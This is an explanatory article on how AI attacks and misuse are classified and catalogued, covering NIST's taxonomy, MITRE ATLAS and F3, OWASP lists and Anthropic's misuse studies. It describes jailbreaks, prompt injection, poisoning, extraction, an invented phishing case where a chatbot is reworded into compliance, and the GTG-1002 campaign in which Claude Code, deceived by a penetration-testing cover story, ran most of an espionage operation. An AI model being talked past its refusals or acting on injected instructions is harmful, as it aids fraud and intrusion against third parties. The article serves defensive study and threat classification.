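# Classifying malicious use of AI models by effect on the model or on the world, and whether to publish catalogues of attacks

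## Attacks on AI models, attacks made with them, and how both are catalogued

A threat taxonomy for AI sorts the ways people attack or misuse AI models into named categories. An attack catalogue is a database of individual attack techniques, cases or prompts, usually arranged according to a taxonomy. Security teams, AI developers and government bodies use both. Some taxonomies sort by the effect on the model, such as whether an attacker has bypassed its safeguards, corrupted its output or extracted its data. Others sort by the effect on the world, meaning what a person does or could do outside the system with the model's help, such as committing fraud or breaking into a company's network. Anyone, including attackers, can access the best-known catalogues.

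In an invented case, a fraudster wants to steal from the customers of a regional bank and asks a commercial chatbot for an email in the bank's name that tells people to confirm their passwords. The chatbot refuses. The fraudster rewords the request for an hour until it complies, then also has it write the text for a copy of the bank's login page. The fraudster sends the email to 6,000 people. Eleven of them enter their passwords, and by the weekend the fraudster has taken $84,000 from their accounts.

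The chatbot's developer and the bank could each write this up. The developer, looking through suspicious conversations, could record a bypassed safeguard. The US standards agency NIST already has a category for this in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It is called misuse enablement, the attacker's goal of getting round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. The bank could record a fraud using the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), which the US non-profit MITRE released in April 2026 after working on it with JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Lloyds and others. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that F3 borrows its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's public database of cyberattack techniques. F3 adds two stages: positioning, in which the fraudster sets up the fraud inside an account, and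 monetization, in which the fraudster turns stolen assets into money they can spend.

| | The developer's record | The bank's record |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A user got round the model's refusals | A fraudster emptied customers' accounts |
| Category | Misuse enablement | Resource development, initial access, positioning, execution, monetization |
| Evidence | The conversation, the model version, the safeguard that failed | The email, the fake website, the logins, the transfers |
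| Harm | Phishing text, no known victim | Eleven customers, $84,000 |
| Missing | What the user did with the text | The chatbot |

The bank's record leaves out the chatbot because of how F3 defines a technique. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) requires that the institution be able to see a technique's effects during the incident. A bank sees an email and a fake website, and usually cannot tell from either whether a model wrote the words. F3 also defines a technique as something the fraudster does, as distinct from the tool that does it. So even a bank that knew about the chatbot would file the episode under "create fake materials", with the chatbot as a detail at most. The developer can see the chatbot produce the text, but loses sight of it once the user copies it out.

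Each record can also exist without the other. A researcher who gets past a model's refusals in a test and deletes the result has affected the model but harmed no one. A fraudster can ask for a polite notice about account security and use it to rob people, but the developer would have nothing to record because no safeguard would block the request.

### The basic terms

A safeguard is a technical measure that limits what a model will do. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, give them standing instructions in a system prompt that comes before the user's first message, and run separate classifiers that block requests or answers. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what its safeguards should block.

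Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a model already has. People often use the term to mean jailbreaking, but it is broader. Sometimes an attacker hides the text in a document or web page the model will read. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets an attacker smuggle commands into a database along with ordinary data. For example, an assistant that summarises someone's incoming mail might read a message telling it to forward the owner's contacts to a stranger. The person using the assistant is then the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The terms overlap when a user's jailbreak works by overriding the system prompt.

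In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to change how the finished model behaves, for instance by planting a phrase that later switches off its refusals. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model queries to work out details of its architecture or its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows a model's internals can build stronger attacks on it.

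Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. Dual use has long been familiar in cybersecurity. In its account of how it designed ATT&CK, MITRE (2020) defines a "tool" as software that a defender, a hired tester or an adversary could use. Jailbreak prompts are also dual-use, since a fraudster can use one to make a model write a phishing email and a developer can use the same prompt to test whether a fix has worked. Phishing emails have a legitimate use too, as many companies send fake ones to train their staff.

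### Taxonomies, catalogues, incident databases and severity scales

Ordinary cybersecurity has separate, well-known systems for naming types of flaw, listing particular flaws and scoring their severity. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) compares them. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness in software and hardware. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which dates from 1999, records flaws in particular products, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates their severity. ATT&CK describes what attackers do, which may include exploiting such flaws. AI has systems for the same purposes, but they are newer and overlap more.

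Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks mainly by the property of the system that the attacker violates. They wrote their taxonomy for people who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI, and for people writing later standards, who need to agree on a common vocabulary first. Sorting by consequences in the world has its own history, which includes a much-cited 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Either kind of taxonomy can give the phishing case a name, but neither shows how often such cases happen.

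ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue for AI systems and a companion to ATT&CK, its general catalogue. The July 2026 edition of the ATLAS data (MITRE, 2026) groups techniques under 16 tactics and gives each technique a number, a description, dates and the kinds of system it applies to. ATT&CK is much larger, with 227 techniques for corporate networks alone in its October 2026 edition. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), that edition added techniques in which attackers use AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, so ATT&CK now also covers some attacks made with AI models.

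The main users of catalogues are defenders who want to know what to test for. MITRE (2023) lists threat assessments and internal red teaming (attacking one's own systems to find flaws before attackers do) among the purposes of ATLAS. Large companies help write ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen contributors, including Microsoft, Siemens and several banks, and report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. AI developers also use ATT&CK. For example, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted real misuse by its techniques.

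An incident database records events. The AI Incident Database is probably the largest that the public can search in detail. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,366 incidents, drawn from 5,499 reports, as of March 2026. Researchers search such databases for patterns of harm, and security analysts use them to check whether a theoretical weakness has ever hurt anyone. Regulators want similar records, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

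The invented fraud would be hard to record in an incident database. One classification scheme, the harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, requires a harmed party, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The bank can show the victims and the theft, but not that a chatbot was involved or that its behaviour was directly linked to the harm. Totals from these databases also need careful interpretation. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the fields for type of harm and attacker's intent are optional in the AI Incident Database and that contributors mostly leave them empty.

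A severity scale rates flaws so that people who lack the time to fix them all can decide which to fix first. Krawczyk and colleagues describe a scale for AI, by Pispa and colleagues, with seven levels that run from normal functioning to full control by the attacker. The levels measure effects on the system, so two jailbreaks that gave an attacker the same degree of control could get the same rating, even if one produced a phishing email and the other something far more dangerous.

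Each technique in ATLAS carries a "maturity" label, which is easily mistaken for a severity rating but grades the evidence for the technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A realized technique may therefore have done little damage. The number of techniques in ATLAS is also no guide to the number of attacks, because a feasible technique may never have been used outside research.

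ATLAS also contains case studies, which makes it partly an incident database. One describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of over $77 million. Conversely, Bieringer and colleagues define an "AI security incident" broadly enough to include red-team results, so a count of incidents under their definition would mix crimes with tests. They concede that a stricter wording may be desirable later.

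### How much detail an entry contains

Entries also differ in how specifically they describe an attack. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the four levels that most catalogues use. A tactic is the attacker's reason for acting, a technique is how the attacker acts, a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, and a procedure is a specific implementation that has been observed in use. For attacks on AI models, the useful levels are slightly different: category, technique, documented case and working prompt.

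A catalogue that records only categories would list the fraudster's hour with the chatbot as "misuse enablement", which lets a regulator count cases without giving anyone enough detail to repeat the attack. An entry for a technique describes an approach that many attackers share, such as disguising the purpose of a request. Testers can use it to design trials, though it can also give a beginner an idea. A documented case names the model and the month, and records what the model wrote and what came of it. Defenders can learn from it that the threat is real, but attackers can also learn that the approach has worked on a named product. The working prompt is the exact text, which anyone can paste in until the developer repairs the model, but which the developer also needs because the repair can hardly be verified without it.

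Attack material at the most detailed level is already public. Krawczyk and colleagues review more than a dozen open datasets of prompt injections and jailbreaks, which researchers use to train and test defences. The datasets range from 199 to about 602,000 prompts and vary a good deal in quality; the largest has no labels. Three of the nine databases that Bieringer and colleagues compared in June 2024 described incidents in enough detail for a reader to reproduce them. Bieringer and colleagues consider such detail desirable in some cases, because industry, researchers and market regulators need enough information to act on. Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE code that lets defenders rehearse by running a prompt injection against their organisation's own chatbot, and MITRE plans to release it publicly.

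People disagree over whether to classify an attack by its effect on the model or by its effect on the world, and over whether catalogues of attack techniques should be open to everyone. The two disputes are connected because the way an entry describes an attack affects what attackers can learn from it. A record of a bypassed safeguard helps people fix the safeguard only if it explains how the safeguard failed, and another attacker can reuse that explanation. A record of a fraud committed with a chatbot's help can omit the conversation with the chatbot, and banks can still learn from it which fake pages and transfers to look for. A new fraudster may learn the scheme from that record, but not how to get past the model's refusals.

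MITRE's ATLAS lists searching open research on AI vulnerabilities, including for ready-made implementations, as a separate attack technique. This entry is relevant to the empirical question of how much attackers learn from published work. The July 2026 edition labels the technique's maturity "demonstrated", one step below "realized".

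## Classifying attacks by what happens to the model

People who classify attacks by their effect on the model mostly want to repair the model. Suppose a bank's chatbot starts recommending a fake investment site. An attacker may have planted false text in the model's training data, or hidden an instruction in a web page that the chatbot reads when it answers questions. Customers lose the same money either way, but the repairs are very different. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers guard against planted data by also publishing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, so that developers can check what they download. Hashes don't help with a web page that the chatbot reads for the first time while answering a question. The bank instead has to treat the model as untrusted and limit what the chatbot can do after reading text from strangers.

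Knowing what happened to the model, rather than how much the customers lost, would help the bank choose between these repairs. Developers also tend to have the evidence needed to classify attacks this way.

A shared vocabulary can also help teams notice when they are defending against the same attack. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) searched 932 studies of attacks on language models and found one automated method for generating jailbreaks under 29 different names.

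### NIST's taxonomy

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes NIST's taxonomy and its companion risk management framework as the main US federal reference for AI security risk. In the March 2025 edition, numbered NIST AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along five dimensions:

- the type of AI system, which is either predictive (it classifies or forecasts) or generative (it produces text, images or other content)
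- the stage of the model's life at which the attack takes place
- the attacker's goals and objectives
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge of the system

The fraudster who reworded a request until a chatbot wrote a phishing email attacked a generative system after deployment, and the objective was misuse enablement. The fraudster could send queries to the model but could not change its training data or parameters. Because the fraudster knew almost nothing about how the model works, this was a "black-box" attack. An insider who knew the model's parameters and training data could mount a "white-box" attack with the same objective. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how well a system withstands the worst case.

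Three of the objectives (availability, integrity and privacy) come from ordinary computer security, where privacy is usually called confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues added misuse enablement for generative AI.

An attacker who targets availability wants to stop other people from getting timely answers. For example, the attacker could hide text in a web page that makes an assistant start a long, pointless task whenever it reads the page.

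An attacker who targets integrity wants the system to produce output that serves the attacker. Researchers have shown that poisoned training data can lead a coding assistant to suggest insecure code, which the attacker could later exploit in other people's software. An attacker may need to poison only about 0.001% of the training data to cause failures, according to Vassilev (2025) in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*.

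Privacy attacks target information that the system should keep private, such as its training data, its parameters or the documents it can search. For instance, a user might get a company's chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which may contain details that matter for security.

Unlike the other three objectives, misuse enablement, which is the fraudster's, may leave the system working perfectly well for everyone, including the attacker. The owner's restrictions usually protect people outside the system, such as the bank's customers.

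Vassilev and colleagues do not list the misuses that developers try to prevent. They reason that methods of getting round safeguards are often the same for different models and kinds of misuse, so a taxonomy can cover the methods without naming particular harms. They cite several findings in support. Automated searches have found strings of text, called universal jailbreaks, that make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Some also work on models other than the one they were found on, so an attacker can develop a method on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and use it on a commercial model. An attacker can also use poisoning to plant a phrase that switches off refusals of every kind.

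Part of the explanation is that a model learns its abilities from much more varied text than developers use to teach it to refuse, so it can understand some requests that its safety training did not cover. This gap is not specific to any subject, so a method that exploits it may work as well for a phishing email as for a recipe for explosives.

The 2025 edition also introduced an index that gives each class of attack a number. Vassilev explained that the numbers let people refer to attacks precisely and make it easier for companies to build tools that check compliance. For generative AI, the index has nine classes under privacy, six under integrity and three under availability. The only class under misuse is prompt injection, which also appears under the other three objectives with the same number, NISTAML.018. The number therefore identifies the attacker's method but not their purpose. A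 tool that logged only the number could not distinguish someone who stole a system prompt from someone who got help with a weapon.

The single entry under misuse is also narrower than the rest of the document, which includes a diagram connecting misuse to several other classes of attack. One of these is fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone trains a model further to remove its refusals.

### The 2026 draft on agents

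NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, in which a model plans and takes actions using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Vassilev and colleagues still arrange attacks by learning method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but have added a separate index of attacks on agents.

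The 2025 edition's section on agent security took up less than a page, but the edition covered some relevant attacks elsewhere. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* credits it with naming several of the most serious threats to groups of agents, such as prompt injection through their shared memory. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on agent security in a Federal Register notice (2026) that mentioned research by NIST staff on hijacking agents.

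NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI", though the new term can suggest a more advanced system than NIST means. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines SI agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. This definition has no minimum level of ability, so it would cover many ordinary AI agents.

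An attack's effect on the model is easier to connect to its effect on the world when the model is an agent. When an attacker gets a chatbot to write a phishing email, a person still has to send it. An agent with access to an email account can send it in the same session, so its logs would show at least part of what happened in the world. A developer might still classify the episode as misuse enablement, but would not have to guess what the user did with the text.

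### ATLAS and OWASP's lists

MITRE arranges ATLAS by the steps of an attack, which it calls tactics. They run roughly in the order an attacker would need them, from reconnaissance and initial access to exfiltration (getting data out) and impact. Most come from ATT&CK, but MITRE added some for AI. In "AI model access", the attacker gains a way to query or inspect a model. In "AI attack staging", the attacker prepares the attack, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on. Each technique belongs to one or more tactics, and its entry can link to sub-techniques, mitigations and case studies.

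An ATLAS case study divides an incident into steps and matches each step to a technique. Vassilev and colleagues cite one in which someone submitted slightly different samples of the same ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, so that the service would misclassify it. NIST's taxonomy classifies this as a poisoning attack. The ATLAS case study begins earlier, when the attacker obtains a tool for altering the samples, so a defender who reads it can look for ways to interrupt the attack before any poisoned data arrives.

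ATLAS lists jailbreaking as a separate technique, and MITRE treats it as a step towards some further end. ATLAS records some of those ends. One of its techniques under impact, "external harms", has sub-techniques such as financial harm and reputational harm. But these headings are so broad that a fraud of $84,000 would fall under the same one as a fraud of $84 million.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, writes mainly for people who build applications. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for applications that use language models begins with prompt injection and ends with "unbounded consumption", in which excessive use of a model slows the application down or runs up its owner's costs. Each entry describes a risk, gives examples and attack scenarios, and suggests how to prevent it. Some of these risks can arise without an attacker. "Excessive agency" covers an application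 that has more permissions than it needs, and "misinformation" covers a model that makes things up. OWASP published a second list, on agents, in December 2025. It begins with attackers who redirect an agent's goals, and also covers misuse of an agent's tools and poisoning of its memory.

Taxonomies differ in where they place jailbreaks. OWASP treats them as a form of prompt injection, while NIST lists bypassing safeguards as a separate objective. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, puts jailbreaks under integrity, together with attacks that bias an agent's decisions. Anyone combining figures from several taxonomies therefore has to check what each category contains, because a rise in "integrity" attacks might consist entirely of jailbreaks.

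Taxonomies of attacks on agents also sort by different things. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) groups attacks by what the attacker can reach at the time of the attack. Attackers with the least access cannot interact with the agent, but can alter a web page or document that it may read. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) assigns each attack to exactly one of eight classes, according to the mechanism that decided the outcome, and records the attacker's objective and the impact separately. Prompt injection therefore appears once, compared with four times in NIST's index for generative AI. However, when an attacker used several mechanisms, someone has to judge which one was decisive.

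### A matrix of targets and techniques

A taxonomy of effects on the model can also show which attacks nobody is testing for. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built one partly for this purpose and published it in May 2026. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to search 932 studies for every attack that someone could carry out through a deployed model's inputs. They merged duplicates among the 6,366 mentions it found, leaving 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted these into 507 narrow types called leaves. They found no example of 106 leaves in the studies, but knew of these attacks from other security literature or had worked out that they were possible.

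Iyer and colleagues then placed the leaves in a grid. The rows are the attacker's targets, which they derived from STRIDE, an established method for thinking through threats to software. The columns are the layers of defence that the attacker gets past. In the table below, each number is a count of leaves, and an asterisk marks a cell that at least one of three main benchmarks (standard sets of tests) covers fully or partly.

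| Target | Priority of instructions | Safety training | Input filters | Text-only safeguards | Trust boundaries | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safeguards | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 |
| Extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

"Priority of instructions" is the rule that a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Attackers can avoid text-only safeguards by putting a request in an image or a recording. Trust boundaries separate the user's instructions from outside material the model reads, such as web pages.

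About three quarters of the leaves (377 of 507) are ways of bypassing safeguards. HarmBench, a benchmark that uses 18 attack methods to try to elicit 510 harmful behaviours, tests only this kind of attack. The other two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test whether hostile text can take over an agent or make it leak information. Together the three cover at most six of the 24 cells, and Iyer and colleagues found that adding three more benchmarks covered no new cells.

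None of the six benchmarks covers disruption of service or attacks on a model's internals. One published attack of the first kind made a model produce 46 times as much text as normal, which someone has to pay for. On one set of harmful requests, an attack of the second kind succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a method that the benchmarks do include. A developer whose model did well on all six benchmarks would not know how well it resists either kind of attack.

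The 25% figure counts five cells that contain no leaves, where a benchmark designer would have little to test. Without them, the benchmarks cover five of 19 cells, or 26%, so the result hardly changes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo do cover one of the empty cells, the one for extracting information across a trust boundary. Iyer and colleagues probably counted attacks of this kind as hijacking when they sorted the leaves, and as extraction when they sorted the benchmarks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo also cover the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two.

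Counting leaves instead of cells changes the result a great deal, because the covered cells contain about 80% of the leaves. Iyer and colleagues reject this measure because they say it confuses how much researchers have studied a threat with how much the threat matters. The objection is fair, but counting cells does not measure how much a threat matters either. It gives the cell with one leaf the same weight as the cell with 125, and neither leaf count indicates how much damage an attack could do.

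Most of the sorting seems sound, since people who checked 200 of the model's classifications judged 92% of them correct. The collection of studies is large but incomplete. When Iyer and colleagues compared it with the references of an independent survey, it contained only eight of the 26 relevant papers, though their taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18.

### Severity, and misuse without a bypass

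Someone who tricks a chatbot into writing an obscene limerick and someone who tricks it into helping with a nerve agent have both achieved misuse enablement in NIST's taxonomy. If they used the same method, they would also share a cell in the matrix. So a developer who recorded 300 bypasses in October and 200 in November could not tell from the totals whether the danger had fallen. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because they think it depends on how people use the system. Several groups have tried to address this by scoring the severity of jailbreaks.

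A more basic problem is that some misuse does not bypass any restrictions, as when a fraudster asks a model for a polite notice about account security. This request is not misuse enablement under NIST's definition, and it does not fit any other attacker objective.

Open-weight models are a less clear-cut case. If a developer trains one to refuse harmful requests and someone retrains it to stop refusing, Vassilev and colleagues would call this fine-tuning circumvention. But the person who retrained it may put the altered model online. A fraudster who downloads that copy, or a model whose developer never gave it safeguards, can use it without circumventing anything. It is also unclear who the "owner" is when people run a model on their own computers. If it is the person running the model, that person can hardly break restrictions that only an owner can impose.

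The category also depends on each developer's policies. If one company's chatbot refuses to explain how to pick a lock and another's explains it to anyone who asks, a locksmith's apprentice might have to jailbreak the first chatbot to get the same explanation. Only the first company would have a bypass to record. If it later relaxed its policy, its count of bypasses would fall without any change in what people did with the answers.

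Defenders of this approach can reply that a security taxonomy is meant to guide repair, not rank harms. The columns of the matrix illustrate this, since an engineer who knows that an attacker got past the input filters knows where to start work, whatever the attacker wanted. NIST likewise pairs its classes of attack with mitigations, and it addresses harm in other work. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), for example, covers harms from misuse as well as attacks on the systems themselves.

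NIST's observation that the same methods often work for many kinds of misuse supports this reply. If a method that produced a limerick would also produce instructions for a nerve agent, the limerick is a poor guide to how urgently the developer should fix the flaw. A team that ranked reports by actual harm would put this one at the bottom and might leave a dangerous method working for months.

A method that gets past a model's ordinary refusals may still fail on the most dangerous subjects, because developers can protect those with additional classifiers. To find out, the team has to try the method on dangerous requests, so it needs a list of the harms it is most worried about. It needs the same list to decide what to fix first when it has too few engineers to fix every flaw at once.

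The reply also holds only where there is a safeguard to repair. When a fraudster asks for a polite notice, every safeguard works as its developer intended. The developer might reasonably do nothing, since almost everyone who asks for such a notice has a good reason. In other cases, such as a series of ordinary requests that together amount to planning a fraud, a new safeguard might be worth building. A developer who looks only at bypasses could not know it was needed.

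## Classifying misuse by what the model enables in the world

People who classify misuse by its effect on the world focus on harms to the public, such as fraud and intrusion, because they think a bypassed refusal does no harm by itself. In the invented fraud, eleven customers lost $84,000 because someone stole their passwords, and it made no difference to them whether a chatbot had first refused to help the fraudster. A government choosing between hiring fraud investigators and biosecurity staff needs to know how much harm of each kind involves AI models, which it can't learn from a count of bypasses.

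Harm categories also cover misuse that the model never refuses, and they stay comparable when a developer relaxes its policy. Police forces, banks and insurers already count crime in roughly this way, so a government could compare fraud committed with a chatbot's help to fraud in general. Much of the defence against misuse also happens outside AI companies, where a bank, for example, can delay a suspicious transfer without knowing anything about refusal training.

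The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that classifies AI incidents by harm. Its entry *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) describes hackers who used AI to steal data from government computer systems in Mexico but failed to reach the equipment that controls the water supply. The OECD still labels the episode an incident rather than a hazard, because the theft was itself a harm and AI had a direct role in it. The entry also lists the industries and groups of people affected, so a ministry could use such records to see which industries attackers hit most often.

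### From three domains to seven harm areas

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) presented the best-known early scheme of this kind. It divided threats into three domains: digital security, which included automated hacking and phishing tailored to individuals; physical security, which included attacks with drones; and political security, which included surveillance, propaganda and deception. The digital domain also included attacks on AI systems themselves, such as data poisoning, so the scheme did not classify threats only by their effects on the world.

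Brundage and colleagues were forecasting misuse before anyone could ask a public chatbot to write a phishing email, so they relied heavily on research demonstrations and imagined scenarios. AI companies now publish reports on misuse they have found on their own services, and the categories in these reports are the closest thing to a successor. The August 2025 report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four fraud cases, including a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards.

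Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September 2026 report, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven harm areas, most of which fit into the 2018 domains:

| 2018 domain | Closest harm areas in Anthropic's 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Digital | Cyber operations; scams and fraud |
| Physical | Biological misuse; conventional weapons development |
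| Political | Influence operations; surveillance |
| None | Distillation |

Distillation means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities. When someone does this without permission, the immediate victim is the original model's developer, so unauthorized distillation has more in common with model extraction, one of the privacy attacks in NIST's taxonomy, than with the other six areas.

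The seven areas are more useful than three domains for deciding who should respond, since dangerous viruses and missiles are usually handled by different people. But each area is still broad. According to CyberScoop, the cases in the report include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign, an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates, and breaches by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. The areas also overlap. The espionage group read officials' private messages and gained access to live camera feeds, which might count as surveillance. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a shop for stolen payment cards, which might count as fraud. Anthropic describes both under cyber operations, so anyone counting cases by area would need a rule for such overlaps.

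Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in the same month. Its scope is wider in one respect, because it covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Google's Gemini. Its subtitle, "From Prompting to Autonomy", refers to how attackers use AI, whereas Anthropic's seven areas mostly refer to what they use it for. A fraud and an espionage campaign could both be highly autonomous. Both companies are interested in distillation, which Google put in the title of its February 2026 edition. Adding the two companies' cases together could count some twice, because a campaign that used Claude might appear in both reports.

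Anthropic also records autonomy. *AI in the Crosshairs* (Maier, 2026) describes four levels in the September report, from lowest to highest: a chat assistant, operations that a person directs, groups of agents that need little human input, and jobs that run on a schedule without anyone present. The idea of grading autonomy separately from harm came from a problem Anthropic had met a few months earlier.

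### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how attackers had used Claude. They started with accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. They kept the 832 accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. For each one, they produced a summary of the activity, extracted the techniques from it and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK.

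This gave them 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques (counting sub-techniques) and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. An observation seems to be roughly one technique recorded for one account, since there are about 17 observations per account and the median account used 16 techniques. The total is therefore not a count of attacks or victims.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
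| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement is when an attacker who has broken into one computer moves to others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, while 560 used it to develop malware. Most of these attackers wanted help preparing for an intrusion, and far fewer used the model to make decisions during one.

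These shares describe the accounts in the sample and may not hold for all malicious users. Someone who asked for one phishing email and left would have given investigators little to map. Accounts also don't always belong to the people using them. In one case from the September report, an attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

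Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but the mix changed a little. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets this as a move towards later and more complex stages of attack, which once required a skilled person.

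### Why the risk score adds

The score has three components: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the attacker asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Security analysts traditionally multiply when they estimate risk:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

If any factor is zero, the risk is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attacker who lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which accounts and techniques most deserved a defender's attention, so they added their components.

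One example is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. Suppose each component is scored from 0 to 10 and this user gets, to invent some numbers, 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for potential impact. Multiplying the scores gives 0, so the company would ignore the account, whereas adding them gives 17 out of 30, so someone would probably look at it. The same reasoning applies to a criminal who has built malware with Claude but has no known victim, because a company would rather find that person before there is a victim.

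Because the points are added together, however, a skilled state hacker could score points for skill and state ties even if the model provided almost no help. Two accounts with the same total may therefore need very different responses. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict success. Because the impact can be potential rather than actual, the rise from 33% to 56% is not a measured rise in harm.

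The score did let Guru and colleagues test the common assumption among security teams that attackers are more dangerous if they are skilled or use many techniques. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, where 1 would be a perfect match. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. They removed skill from the total for this second comparison to avoid comparing skill partly with itself. Removing skill hardly changed the ranking of accounts.

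Lateral movement was a better indicator. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. But some of this difference may be built into the score, because an attacker who gets a model to work inside a victim's network will tend to score high on both contribution and impact. Removing skill from the total does not rule this out.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

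The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In September 2025, the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The attackers had convinced Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences.

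GTG-1002 stood out because of the software the attackers built around the model. They connected Claude to ordinary, freely available security-testing tools, which let it run a command, examine the result and decide what to do next. Claude worked this way from reconnaissance through to data theft, and people intervened only at a few important points. By the usual measures, GTG-1002 was unremarkable. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

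ATT&CK had an ID for nearly every step of this process, but none for the process itself. Guru and colleagues report that all 13,873 of their observations fitted ATT&CK's categories, but this is weak evidence that the categories are complete, because they had searched the summaries for techniques that they could map. Counting techniques in the existing categories could not have revealed the missing one. They noticed the gap because they had a separate measure of risk, without which the most dangerous attacker looked ordinary.

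A taxonomy that lists actions can leave out how they fit together. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the original report on GTG-1002, describes the attack in phases, starting with the choice of targets, and explains what Claude did in each phase and where people supervised it. An analyst who converts that account into a set of technique numbers loses the order of the phases and the division of labour between Claude and people.

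MITRE's own entry for the campaign has the same limitation. In August 2026, it listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and testing stolen passwords. The written summary mentions "minimal human involvement", and a note beside one technique states that Claude collected data without human direction. But an analyst could not search the database by technique to find other campaigns that an AI model had orchestrated.

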